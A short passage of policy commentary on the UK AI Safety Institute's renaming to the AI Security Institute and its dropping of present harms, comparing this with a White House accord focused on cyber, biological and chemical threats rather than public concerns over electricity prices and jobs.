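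The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were probably responding more to the new administration in Washington than to fear of superintelligence, but the institute narrowed its work by dropping present harms. The White House accord has a similar gap. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, while the American backlash that Hindustan Times described was about electricity prices and jobs.
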